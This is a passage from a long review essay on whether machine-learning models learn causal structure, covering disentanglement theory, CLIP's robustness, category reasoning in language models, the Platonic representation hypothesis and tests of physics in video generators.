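Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, tested the link with causation more directly, using tabular data. They compared models trained only on features that influence the target with models trained on every available feature. The models trained on every feature were always more accurate, in both familiar and new environments. Restricting a model to causal features also did not reduce the drop in accuracy between environments. Methods designed to find causal predictors did no better than ordinary methods trained on the causal features.

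However, the theorem about direct causes allows interventions of any size, while real environments may differ only a little. Features that are not causes can also be reliable. For example, fever is an effect of infection, and a doctor who ignored it would make worse diagnoses. Nastl and Hardt's result is therefore evidence against using only direct causes, but not against causal kinds, which observers normally recognize by their effects.

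### Why observation alone is not enough

Comparing environments can show that a correlation is unstable without revealing which underlying factors produced the data. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that unlabelled observations cannot identify those factors without further assumptions.

Suppose that the animals in a collection of pictures differ only in length and darkness. Each is measured in standard deviations from the average, follows a normal distribution and is independent of the other. Now define

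*u* = (length + darkness)/√2 and *v* = (length − darkness)/√2.

These two quantities are also normal and independent, and length and darkness can be calculated from *u* and *v*. A model that generates pictures from *u* and *v* can therefore produce exactly the same pictures, equally often, as one that uses length and darkness, so more pictures will never show which pair is the real one. But an animal that grows longer without changing colour changes in both *u* and *v*.

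The theorem extends this to any two or more independent, continuously varying factors. Infinitely many alternative sets of factors produce the same observations, even though every new factor depends on every old one. This is consistent with the result about natural latents, which are unique only up to translation. Each set can be translated into any other without losing information, but the translation does not preserve which things can change separately.

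Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods designed to separate factors without labels. Random starting values and settings affected the results more than the choice of method did, and the researchers found no way to identify the good models without labels. The theorem does not rule out a method whose built-in assumptions happen to suit a particular data set. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) recommends that researchers explicitly state those assumptions, or the supervision they rely on.

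### Interventions, pairs and sequences

An intervention can help a learner choose between the two descriptions. Suppose a keeper gives the animals more food, which makes them one standard deviation longer on average without changing their colour. In new pictures, average length has changed but average darkness has not, whereas *u* and *v* have both risen by 0.71 on average. A learner that assumes the keeper changed only one factor can reject *u* and *v*.

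Causal representation learning is the field that studies when this works. Its theorems say that factors are identifiable, which usually means that a learned factor *Z*ⱼ satisfies

*Z*ⱼ = ψⱼ(*Z*\*_π(*j*)),

where the *Z*\* are the true factors, π puts them in some order and ψⱼ is an invertible change of scale. As *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) explains, each learned factor then corresponds to one true factor. A model may list darkness first, or record the logarithm of length, but it can't mix the two. Some theorems guarantee only that the model separates groups of factors, and leave the factors within a group mixed.

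*Concept Modulation Models* (2026) reviews several kinds of data that can help a learner recover causal structure. One kind consists of separate collections of observations from different interventions. The learner need not know which factor each intervention changed, provided that it changed only one and the factors influence each other linearly, with normally distributed noise. Other results do not require linearity but leave some ambiguity. A learner can also use pairs of observations from before and after an intervention, if everything the intervention did not affect stayed the same. Sequences over time can work too if the data record what someone intervened on.

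Recovering both the factors and the causal relations between them requires more from the data than recovering the factors alone. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) says that it typically requires several interventions on the factors. For linear systems, *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025) proves that *d* suitable environments are enough to recover *d* factors and their causal relations, though some ambiguity remains.

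Researchers can imitate interventions by cropping, recolouring or rotating a picture and training a network to treat the versions alike. *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (2025) cites a 2021 proof that such paired views can make representations identifiable. The network learns to ignore whatever the alterations change, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe the practice as removing features. Recolouring should help a network that has to recognize cows on sand, but it could harm one that has to recognize a disease by its colour.

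All of these theorems need assumptions that real data may not satisfy. Many require that the observation determine the factors, which fails when, for example, a wave hides half of a dolphin. Many assume unlimited data. The theorems show that the information is available in principle, but they don't show that a network trained on ordinary photographs will use it. Most photographs also come with no record of an intervention.

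### Records of other agents' experiments

A learner does not have to carry out the interventions itself. A hospital might have 100 severely ill patients and 100 mildly ill ones, and a drug that raises the recovery rate from 30% to 50% in the severe group and from 80% to 90% in the mild group. Doctors give it to 80 of the severe patients and 20 of the mild ones. Of the 100 patients who take it, 58 recover, compared with 70 of the 100 who do not. A model trained on these records without information about severity would correctly predict that patients on the drug recover less often, but it would be wrong about the drug's effect.

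If doctors had assigned the drug at random within each group, about 70% of those who took it would have recovered, compared with 55% of those who did not. A model trained on the results of such a trial learns passively, but from data that contain an intervention. It still has to distinguish trial records from records of ordinary treatment.

Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Passive Learning of Active Causal Strategies in Agents and Language Models*, showed that passive records can also teach agents a method for finding causes. They trained agents to imitate experts who first experimented to find out which variables affected which, then used the results to reach a goal. When the agents could act for themselves, they discovered and used causal links that had never appeared in their training data. In a more complex setting, plain-language explanations helped, and even let agents choose the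 right cue when the cues had been perfectly correlated in training. Because the agents had learned a method rather than the causes themselves, they still had to experiment on each new system.

### Scale and coverage

With ten times as many photographs from the same pastures, the background would still predict the label correctly 95% of the time. A larger collection makes the background a less reliable cue only if it also includes more kinds of place. CLIP is the best-studied case, because the original models performed much better on unusual pictures than networks trained on ImageNet did.

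*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) ruled out training set size, the use of language and the loss function as explanations for CLIP's large improvement in robustness. Replacing ImageNet pictures with YFCC, a collection of photographs from the web, changed robustness substantially. Captions still helped indirectly, because they make it easy to assemble a broad collection.

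The source of CLIP's training pictures may have mattered because varied pictures taught it better features, or because the collection contained pictures much like those in the tests. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested this by deleting training pictures that resembled the test pictures more closely than ImageNet's pictures do. Models trained on the rest lost little accuracy and still did far better on unusual pictures than comparable models trained on ImageNet.

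Close resemblance between training and test pictures therefore can't fully explain CLIP's performance. But deleting the closest matches may leave many pictures of the same type. If the test consists of sketches, for example, a model can still learn from thousands of other sketches. The result also depends on how one measures resemblance, as Goodman's argument about similarity implies. The result is good evidence that CLIP does more than match near-copies, but weaker evidence that it can handle a type of picture it has never seen.

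Coverage also matters in the theory of invariance. Rosenfeld and colleagues' non-linear result implies that IRM works only if the training environments roughly cover the environments where people will use the model, and in that case ordinary training may be enough. Arjovsky and colleagues make a similar point about tasks that some rule can solve perfectly. Such a rule makes no errors in any environment, so ordinary training could find it with data from enough environments.

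Coverage depends more on the number of independent sources than on the number of examples. The 900 related proteins in the earlier example were evidence of perhaps one change in one ancestor, and a million photographs from one region can be just as repetitive. Broad collections also contain correlations. For example, cows probably stand on grass in most of the world's photographs of them.

The table compares the conditions. It lists IRM separately because it is a way of using varied environments, not a kind of data.

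| Condition | Why it helps | Evidence | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied environments | Unstable cues become less reliable in the pooled data | An environment with a reversed correlation closed most of the gap on Colored MNIST | Small differences between environments may not change the best rule |
| IRM on varied environments | It penalizes features whose relation to the label differs between environments | 66.9% against 17.1% on Colored MNIST, but no average gain in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's tests | It may need very many environments, and its settings are hard to choose |
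| Interventions, before-and-after pairs and sequences | They show which factors can change separately | Mathematical proofs of identifiability | The proofs need strong assumptions, and most data record no interventions |
| Records of experiments | They contain the results of interventions and show how to experiment | Agents trained by Lampinen and colleagues found new causal links | The agents still had to experiment on new systems |
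| Broad coverage | More of the cases a model will meet resemble something in its training data | Changing the source of CLIP's pictures changed its robustness | Common correlations persist, and success may reflect familiar types of picture |

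## What does language add to what images can teach?

Language can give a model facts about dolphins that ordinary photographs don't show, such as that they produce milk and that their ancestors walked on land. People have written both facts down many times. Text records the results of many dissections, experiments and fossil finds, so a model that learns to predict text has to predict many of their conclusions.

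A language model could learn to say that whales are mammals without learning much about whales. To complete "Whales are not fish but", it only needs to have learned that "mammals" usually comes next. That association might not affect what the model predicts about a whale's bones or young, so stating the right category is weak evidence that the model relies on it. New inferences are better evidence. If told that scientists had found an unknown hormone in cows, a model that relies on the category "mammal" should expect the hormone in whales more than in tuna.

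### True in principle or merely common

"Tigers are striped" and "cars have radios" are both true generalizations, but a tiger has stripes because it is a tiger, whereas cars just tend to have radios. Psychologists call the first property principled and the second statistical. Sandeep Prasada and others have argued that people cannot learn this distinction by association, because the form of the sentences doesn't mark it. Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2024), in *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction*, tested whether language models can learn it from text.

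Hu and colleagues first collected ratings of 208 such statements from 84 people, on a scale from −3 (completely false) to 3 (completely true). "Airplanes have wings" averaged 2.9, and still 2.6 when the sentence began "Because they are airplanes". Adding the same phrase lowered the rating for airplanes having passengers from 1.8 to 0.6. People also rated prevalence, meaning how likely an airplane is to have each property. Principled properties tend to be more common, so a model that tracked only prevalence would seem to have learned the distinction. People's "because" ratings separated the two types of property almost as well after the researchers controlled for prevalence.

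For six older models, including BERT and GPT-2, the researchers measured the similarity between the embeddings of a thing and a property, such as "airplanes" and "have wings". Principled properties scored higher, but the difference largely disappeared when the researchers held prevalence constant. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 instead rated the statements on the same scale as the human participants. With prevalence controlled, GPT-3.5's "because" ratings barely differed between the two types of property (t = 2.05, where t is an effect's size divided by its statistical uncertainty), while GPT-4's differed clearly (t = 5.18). The item-by-item correlation with human judgments was 0.21 to 0.28 for the older models, 0.49 for GPT-3.5 and 0.61 for GPT-4.

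The older models' failure is hard to interpret, because the similarity between two embeddings may not reflect all the information they contain. The comparison between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is fairer, since both answered the same questions. It supports Hu and colleagues' conclusion that a system can learn the distinction from language, though OpenAI had also trained both models to answer questions and has not disclosed all their training data. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the result does not establish the limits of current models. The result also concerns GPT-4's answers to questions about kinds, and a model could rate "Because they are tigers, tigers are striped" correctly and still not use the category when predicting something new.

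### Extending a new property

Psychologists study such predictions with property induction tasks, in which people learn that one category has an unfamiliar property and judge whether another has it too. In *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models*, Han, Ransom and colleagues (2023) gave people, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 these tasks about mammals, birds and vehicles to look for eleven patterns known from human reasoning. For example, people think rabbits are more likely to have a property shared by lions and giraffes than one shared by lions and tigers, because lions and giraffes are a more diverse pair.

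GPT-3.5 missed many of the patterns. GPT-4 reproduced all but one, in which extra evidence weakens an argument. When people are told that flies have a property, they think bees may well have it too. They are less sure about bees when told that orangutans also have it, apparently because including orangutans suggests that the property has nothing to do with being an insect.

Han and colleagues describe a psychological theory from 1990 that accounts for all eleven patterns using only the similarities between categories and the larger categories that contain them. GPT-4's success therefore does not show that it reasons about causes. To find out whether a model uses similarity or category membership, a test has to include cases where the two lead to different answers.

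In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) tested how similarity affects property inferences in four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. They asked questions such as whether penguins are "daxable", given that birds are. Half of the 4,032 pairs matched a category with one of its members, and half matched it with something outside the category. One measure of similarity came from experiments in which people picked the odd one out of three things. On that measure, a bee is closer to the average bird (0.92) than a penguin is (0.82), so a model that relies on similarity should extend the property to bees before penguins.

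On the pairs chosen with this measure, the models answered 79% to 85% of the questions correctly, where guessing would get 50%. They usually extended the property to category members even when similarity was low, but they were more likely to do so when it was high, and many of their mistakes were consistent with judging by similarity. The rank correlation between similarity and the probability of a "yes" was 0.59 to 0.68. Some correlation is inevitable because members usually resemble their category more than non-members do.

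Rodriguez and colleagues also used interchange interventions to find the part of each network's activity that determined its answers. That part reflected both category membership and similarity, which they describe as entangled.

These models therefore rely partly on categories when they make new inferences. The same is true of people, who extend properties from birds to robins more readily than to penguins while agreeing that both are birds. This isn't always a mistake, because "birds are daxable" may be a generalization with exceptions, like "birds fly", and an unusual bird is more likely to be an exception.

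A version of Keil's surgery stories with invented species, which the models can't have read about, would be a harder test. The questions should ask about more than the animal's name, such as its offspring or its susceptibility to a disease. If the test uses pictures, it should also check that the models recognize the animals, because a failure of recognition could otherwise look like a failure of reasoning. *Bears, all bears, and some bears* (2026), which studies how models extend a new property to a category shown in an image, first checks that each model recognizes the category across several photographs.

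### A taxonomy of invented words

Testing a model on real animals cannot establish how it learned its categories, because nobody knows everything its training text contained about those animals. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by inventing eight entities and arranging them in a branching tree. The closer two entities were on the tree, the more properties they shared. All the names and properties were made-up words. The researchers then continued training partly trained language models on ordinary text mixed with sentences that stated which entity had which property but never mentioned the tree.

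The text also gave one entity, a "bisder", an extra property, without specifying whether its closest relative, a "ruper", had it. After training only to predict the next word, the models assigned the ruper a higher probability of having this property than of having the extra properties of more distant entities. When Sobotka and colleagues removed the shared properties from the text, the difference disappeared. Clustering the embeddings recovered the tree perfectly for a model with a billion parameters, and nearly perfectly for one with 160 million.

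Larger models extended properties along the tree less than smaller ones trained on the same invented sentences. They also memorized the individual facts faster, which may have made categories less useful for learning them. Additional ordinary training before the invented sentences made models extend properties more, so the result does not imply that large models trained on far more text are worse at this. The models also lost the pattern once the invented sentences stopped appearing in training.

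A pheneticist, who classifies organisms by overall similarity, could have drawn the same tree by counting shared properties. Every shared property was inherited through the tree, and no two branches acquired the same one separately, so overall similarity and position in the tree never conflicted. The experiment therefore shows that language models can find groups whose members share many stated properties, but not that they can tell inherited similarity from convergent similarity.

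That ability may still explain much of what language adds. A zoology book describes many more of a dolphin's traits than a photograph shows, and a pheneticist who counts enough of them will group the dolphin with the cow. Counting traits would not correct errors like the one about the lungfish, where most of the shared traits are ancestral. To correct those errors, the model would have to use what people have written about descent.

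### Captions, prompts and human judgments of similarity

Training on pictures and captions lets language change how a model groups pictures. CLIP learns to place pictures near their captions, so two pictures that look alike can end up far apart if their captions differ. If the text network places "dolphin" near "whale", pictures of dolphins should move towards pictures of whales. But a caption such as "jumping at sunset" moves a picture of a dolphin towards pictures of sunsets. The effect of language on the grouping therefore depends on what people mention in captions, which is often the setting.

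There is some evidence that captions have this effect. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) found in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that CLIP's arrangement of pictures matched language models' arrangement of the captions more closely than other vision models' arrangements did. The match weakened after CLIP was trained further to classify ImageNet photographs.

A prompt can also change a model's answers without changing its parameters. Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025), in *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, showed 28,250 photographs to two open models and asked for short descriptions. They counted how often the descriptions contained the everyday name, such as "dog" instead of "animal" or a breed. Llama 3.2 Vision used the everyday name 60% of the time and Molmo 52%. When the prompt told the models to act as experts, the figures fell to 54% and 49%. Human experts also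 use more specific names in their own field.

However, the expert prompt made the models first name a profession and claim to belong to it within the same limit of 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), so some answers may have been cut off. An answer without the expected name could also be a mistake or a synonym. Even a real shift towards specific names would not mean that the models had regrouped the objects, since someone who says "poodle" instead of "dog" still thinks of poodles as dogs. Pictures that combine a cat's shape with an elephant's texture are a better test of whether prompts change which visual cues a model uses. If a model answers "cat" when asked about the shape and "elephant" when asked about the texture, both cues are available to it and the prompt determines which one it uses.

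Researchers can also make a vision model's representations more like people's by training it on human judgments of similarity. Demircan, Binz and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations*, made representations more human-like without such training. They extracted thousands of features from CLIP, such as "small animals" or "fabric items", and turned each into a task. A network received a series of pictures, with feedback after each one, and had to infer which feature the task was about. In the process it learned to reweight and combine the numbers in the original embeddings.

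The new embeddings predicted people's choices of the odd one out better than the originals for all four image networks the researchers tried. The embeddings usually improved less when training used the same tasks but didn't require working out each one from feedback. Demircan and colleagues say the training used no human data, meaning no human judgments or brain recordings. But the tasks came from CLIP, which had learned from captions people wrote, so human categories may have entered the training through those captions.

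Matching human judgments more closely helps a model anticipate what people will find similar, but it is not the same as grouping things by their causes. When people chose the odd one out, their choices placed the bee closer to the average bird than the penguin was, so a model that matched those choices perfectly would do the same. The adults in Gelman and Markman's study could see which animals looked alike but usually drew inferences by category. Models trained on similarity judgments learn which things look alike to people, but they don't necessarily learn to draw inferences by category.

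### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Language models and vision models arrange things in somewhat similar ways in their embeddings, even when trained separately. Huh and colleagues proposed that this happens because pictures and sentences record the same world. As models become more capable, their embeddings should increasingly reflect that world's statistics and therefore become more alike. They call this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's story of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall.

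To measure agreement, they took 1,024 pictures with captions from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten nearest pictures according to a vision model. For its caption, they found the ten nearest captions according to a language model. The score for item *i* is

*s*ᵢ = (number of neighbours in both lists) / *k*,

with *k* = 10, and the overall score is the average. For example, suppose that *k* is 2, the vision model places a dolphin nearest to a shark and a whale, and the language model places it nearest to a whale and a cow. The lists share one neighbour, so the dolphin scores 0.5. Identical arrangements score 1, and unrelated ones score about 10/1,023, or 0.01, on the Wikipedia set.

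Agreement rose steadily as language models became better at predicting text, but the highest score was only about 0.16, meaning that on average fewer than two of the ten neighbours were the same. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining mismatch was noise or real disagreement. They also compared 78 vision models and found that the more capable ones were more alike.

They supported the hypothesis with a proof about an idealized world in which every event has exactly one picture and one description. Certain training methods, which bring together the embeddings of things that occur close together in time, make the similarity of *a* and *b* equal, apart from a constant, to

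ln[P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) × P(*b*))],

where P(*a*, *b*) is the probability that they occur together. Pictures and descriptions match one to one, so these probabilities are the same for both, and so are the similarities.

This proof doesn't require the shared structure to be causal. Suppose 20% of the research ship's photographs show a cetacean, and the railing appears in exactly those photographs. The value for "cetacean" and "railing" is then ln(0.20/0.04) ≈ 1.61. If the ship's written log mentions everything in the photographs, the value for the log is also 1.61. Two ideal models, one trained on the photographs and one on the log, would agree perfectly on this value, even though it results from where the photographer happened to stand.

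Huh and colleagues' own example of agreement between images and language is colour, a surface feature. They calculated how often colours occur together in photographs and compared the result with language models' embeddings of colour words. In both, the arrangement of colours was similar to the way people perceive them.

### Is the agreement an effect of the measure?

Several studies have since found faults in the measurements. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that large models can seem to agree more simply because they are large. Some measures give higher scores to longer embeddings even if the numbers are random. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, and deeper models have more pairs of layers that could match well by chance. Gröger and colleagues corrected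 for both effects by shuffling the captions, repeating the whole comparison many times, and counting only agreement beyond what shuffled captions produce.

Before this correction, CKA, a measure based on the overall pattern of similarities, had a correlation of 0.86 with the language models' ability. Afterwards the correlation fell to 0.45, and agreement no longer rose systematically with size. The nearest-neighbour score's correlation with ability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models' representations increasingly match in which things are neighbours, but not in the distances between them. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also reports that the trend with ability is limited to the nearest-neighbour measure.

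Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that even these neighbours are not very close. In a set of 1,024 varied pictures, the ten nearest to a car may include most of the vehicles because there is nothing closer. In a set of millions, a vision model can find cars photographed from the same angle, while a language model finds captions about the same make of car. When they enlarged the set to 15 million, the score for one vision-language pair fell from 0.135 to 0.008. That is still far above chance, but pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept scores of 0.35 or more in their large sets. When they instead counted the nearest 1% of the set as neighbours, agreement between pictures and text stayed stable as the set grew.

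So the two kinds of model agree about broad categories, which are also where looks and causes most often coincide. Koepke and colleagues say the models arrange the details differently, but one of their results fits this claim less well. Within single ImageNet categories, agreement between vision and language models reached 77% to 85% of the level for pairs of vision models. Between category averages, it reached about 84% (0.79 against 0.94), so the disagreement was not clearly concentrated inside the categories. *Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025) does support the broader point. The measures it tested separated matching pictures and captions from obvious mismatches, but were not sensitive enough to detect captions that were wrong only in their details.

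Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models and found that recent ones did not continue the original upward trend when ability was measured by reasoning tests. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, trace part of this to the captions. The correlation between agreement and scores on a general knowledge test was 0.46 with the short, untidy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with careful descriptions written for another set of pictures. It was still 0.59 when the researchers had those descriptions shortened to a tenth of their length. Agreement did not correlate significantly with skill at mathematics, which depends less on knowing what the world looks like.

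With the better captions, agreement between separate vision and language models exceeded 0.3, higher than the agreement between CLIP's picture and text embeddings. Agreement between models trained on the same type of data reached about 0.5.

A single caption is also an unreliable record of a scene, because different people mention different things. Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, treats this as measurement error. Under his assumptions,

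observed agreement = corrected agreement × picture reliability × caption reliability.

The reliabilities lie between 0 and 1 and approach 1 as one averages over more captions or views of the same scene. If the picture reliability is 1, a language model with a corrected agreement of 0.50 and a caption reliability of 0.60 scores 0.30, while one with a corrected agreement of 0.40 and a caption reliability of 0.90 scores 0.36. The second model looks better only because its embeddings change less between captions of the same scene.

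Kutlu found real cases like this. A sentence model with only 22 million parameters outscored every 7-billion-parameter model he tested when he used single captions. On video clips, it fell behind a whole family of language models after the correction. In a direct test of the method, calculations from two captions per clip predicted the agreement for averages of 6, 12 and 18 captions to within 0.004 on average. Comparisons that use one caption per picture may therefore rank language models wrongly.

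Researchers can put the agreement to use, so it is not just an artifact of these measures. In *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) matched picture embeddings with text embeddings without any examples of pictures paired with captions. Their method divides each collection into 30 clusters, pairs up the clusters that have similar relations to the others, and then rotates one space to fit the other. The shared structure is coarse, however. On average, 15.4% of the candidates were closer to an item than its true match was, compared with 50% for random matching. Among 5,000 captions, the right one would rank about 770th. CLIP, which learned from 400 million pairs, would rank it about third.

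### Does agreement come from a shared reality?

A shared world is only one possible source of this structure. People who post photographs and text on the internet tend to photograph what they write about. Koepke and colleagues say this overlap would be enough to produce agreement about broad categories. Training methods may also contribute. Huh and colleagues suggest that a preference for simple solutions makes models more alike, but that preference can also lead different models to the same shortcut. The 89 vision models relied on misleading cues in many of the same categories, so some of their agreement was in their mistakes.

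Philosophers have objected to the inference that models represent reality because they agree with each other. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlations cannot solve the disjunction problem. If part of a network responds to dolphins and sometimes to sharks in murky water, it might represent "dolphin" and make occasional mistakes, or it might represent "dolphin or murky shark" and make none. Finding a second network that responds the same way doesn't settle which is right. The paper recommends studying how a system uses its representations in tasks, much as an interchange intervention does. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that meaning has a common structure across languages, images and sounds, but rejects the Platonic explanation as metaphysically implausible.

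Another reason for caution is that language and vision models agree more when captions describe a picture in more detail, and most of that detail concerns what is visible. In Koepke and colleagues' tests, the gain stopped once captions reached 100 to 250 words. A language model that reads "a grey animal with a fin on its back and a pale belly" gets the surface features in words. If it places the dolphin near the shark, it will agree with a vision model that does the same, but neither model will have grouped the animals by descent.

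If language adds causal kinds that pictures do not show, a good language model should sometimes group things differently from a vision model. It should place the dolphin nearer to the cow, at least for questions about milk or bones, while a model trained only on pictures may keep it beside the shark. In an average score over thousands of pictures, this difference counts as a failure. Researchers could instead compare the two models on selected sets of three, such as dolphin, shark and cow, using captions that give only the animals' names. If better vision models, trained without captions, moved towards the language models' grouping on those sets, that would be much stronger evidence that both kinds of model were learning the causes behind their data.

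## Do models trained on motion learn the laws behind it?

A photograph of a ball in mid-air doesn't show whether the ball is rising or falling. A video does, and it also shows how quickly gravity is changing the ball's speed. Suppose that gravity adds 10 metres per second to the speed of a falling ball every second (the real figure is about 9.8). After 1, 2 and 3 seconds, the ball has fallen 5, 20 and 45 metres. Anyone who knows two of these positions and the acceleration can calculate the next position:

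next = 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (time step)².

If a dropped ball has fallen 5 metres after one second and 20 metres after two, and its acceleration is 10 metres per second squared, it will have fallen 2 × 20 − 5 + 10 = 45 metres after three. Someone who doesn't know the acceleration can work it out from three positions. Videos therefore contain much of the information needed to discover how things fall, and many researchers hope that models trained to predict video will become world models, which simulate how the world behaves.

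But a model could continue the fall by imitating a similar clip from its training data. The result might look plausible even if the ball fell at the wrong rate. It might even be accurate without involving the law, just as Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses decades before Isaac Newton explained that shape by a force. A model that uses the law should apply the same calculation to motion unlike its training data, and to new questions about familiar motion.

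### Simulated balls

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) ran the first systematic test of whether video generators learn the laws of motion. They trained generators from scratch on videos of a simulated two-dimensional world, so that no earlier training could supply the answers. The videos showed a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, or a ball moving sideways as it fell. The generator received the first three frames, which are enough to work out the speed, and produced the rest. The researchers then measured the balls' speeds from the pixels.

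The results were almost perfect for sizes and speeds within the training range. The largest generator in the main comparison, trained on 3 million videos, had an average error of 0.012 for balls at constant speed, close to the 0.010 that comes from the measurement itself. Outside that range, its error was 0.427. More data did not reliably help. A medium-sized generator's error outside the range was 0.433 with 30,000 training videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million. The law here is that the ball keeps its speed, so a generator that had learned it should have been accurate at any speed.

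The generator did better with new combinations of familiar objects. In another simulator, each scene contained a red ball and four of eight types of object, such as bars and jars, which fell and collided. Kang and colleagues held back 10 of the 70 possible combinations for testing. After the generator trained on 6 combinations, people judged 67% of its videos of the held-back combinations physically abnormal. This fell to 18% after training on 30 combinations and 10% after training on 60.

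Kang and colleagues conclude that researchers should increase the variety of combinations, not just the amount of data. Their experiment increased both, since each added combination brought another 100,000 videos. But the generator trained on 6 combinations made abnormal videos of those combinations only 3% of the time, so it probably had enough examples of each.

Other experiments suggest how the generators made their predictions. After training on speeds of 2.5 to 4.0, a generator tended to speed up slower balls. When the training set also included mirror-image videos, a slow ball moving right sometimes reversed direction. Kang and colleagues call this "case-based" generalization, meaning the generator imitates the closest training example instead of applying a rule.

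Which example is closest depends on how the generator compares them. A ball moving right at 1.0 is closer in velocity to one moving right at 2.5 than to one moving left at 2.5, so imitation can explain the reversal only if the generator gives direction little weight.

To find out which features matter most, the researchers trained generators on two of the four possible combinations of a pair of features. After training on red balls and blue squares, a generator turned blue balls into squares and red squares into balls in all 1,400 tests, so colour took priority over shape. The full order of priority was colour, size, velocity, shape. The ranking of size above velocity is less certain. According to the project's web page, *How Far is Video Generation from World Model?*, the generator preserved both in most tests of that pair, with only a slight preference for size.

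The test of colour against velocity is the most relevant to the laws of motion. A video generator trained on slow red balls and fast blue ones made slow blue balls move much faster. Colour has no effect on motion, but it predicted speed perfectly in the training videos, so the model relied on it as a shortcut.

The order may partly reflect how much of the picture each feature affects. A ball covers 79% of a square of the same width, so turning one into the other changes only the corners, while a new colour changes the whole object. Training that penalizes errors in the picture would therefore penalize a wrong shape less than a wrong colour. Like simplicity bias, this would favour a surface feature for reasons unrelated to the law.

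### Can a generator produce the gravity a user asks for?

Kang and colleagues' generators were small and trained only on simple shapes. Commercial generators learn from a much wider range of videos. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, analysed 18,384 videos from Google DeepMind's Veo 2 and Veo 3. Veo 3 could solve many visual tasks without special training, and it could to some extent model buoyancy, air resistance and which materials burn. With ten attempts at each small maze, it solved 78% of the mazes, compared with 14% for Veo 2, released about half a year earlier.

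This is good evidence of broad ability, but the physics tests were qualitative. The researchers gave Veo 3 twelve attempts at each task and judged whether the videos solved it, without measuring how fast anything fell.

In *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear*, Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2025) gave Veo 3 and several open generators a picture of a ball at a known height and timed its fall in the resulting videos. A ball that falls a height *h* in time *t* has an acceleration of 2*h*/*t*². In the generated videos, the acceleration ranged from 0.38 to 2.27 metres per second squared, compared with 9.81 on Earth. Larger models were no more accurate than smaller ones.

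The generators might simply have been producing slow-motion video. Playing a clip at half speed doubles *t* and so divides the apparent gravity by four. But when the researchers corrected each generator's clips by a constant factor, the values still varied widely. The researchers also tested pairs of balls dropped together from different heights. Gravity is the same for both, so

*t*₁²/*t*₂² = *h*₁/*h*₂,

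whatever the frame rate or the scale of the picture. A ball dropped from 4 metres should take twice as long to land as one dropped from 1 metre. Most of the generators violated this rule, typically by making the higher ball lag behind.

Those tests measured the gravity that generators produce by default. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *PHYSWEEP*, asked three open generators for particular values of six quantities: gravity, a pendulum's frequency and damping, a ball's bounciness, a spring's stiffness and the friction on a slope. They gave each generator a picture and a text prompt describing the conditions, such as a setting on the Moon or Jupiter. A program then tracked the object and calculated the quantity from its motion. On simulated videos with correct physics, the same program recovered the values almost exactly.

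None of the three generators detectably followed the requests. In LTX-Video's clips, the object mostly stayed near its starting position. CogVideoX and DynamiCrafter often produced smooth, regular motion at the wrong rate, and the rate depended on the random seed, the number that fixes the noise from which a diffusion model starts. For every request from 5 to 15, CogVideoX produced a gravity of about 11.4 with one seed and about 7.1 with another. These average 9.25, close to Earth's gravity, so a researcher who averaged over seeds could easily miss the problem.

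Researchers had previously suggested two other explanations for such failures. If a generator imitates the familiar case nearest to the request, a request for a gravity of 25 should produce the highest familiar value. If it falls back on a single default, such as the Earth's gravity, every seed should produce the same value. Neither explains a value that changes with the seed but not with the request. However, a generator that ignored the request and imitated a training clip selected by the noise would produce the same pattern, so the result rules out only one kind of imitation, that of the nearest familiar case.

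The evidence is also uneven, because for ten of the 18 combinations of generator and quantity, no clip contained motion that the program could fit. Khanbayov and Kurban could compare the explanations for the other eight, and the seed clearly determined the value in five. For bounciness, all of CogVideoX's usable clips gave values between 0.97 and 1.00, which is close to a single default. The generators were small, two already had newer versions, and the simple synthetic scenes were unlike most of their training videos. A generator might also produce the wrong gravity because it fails to connect the word "Jupiter" with a stronger pull.

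*PhysResponse* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addressed several of these limits. It tested ten generators on 20 types of interaction between household objects, with the physical values stated in the prompt. The rank correlation between requested and recovered gravity ranged from −0.13 to 0.16, compared with 0.77 for correct simulations measured in the same way. MiniMax-H3 had the smallest errors for gravity, yet in one clip it produced 11.8 m/s² when asked for the Moon's gravity, which is about 1.6 m/s².

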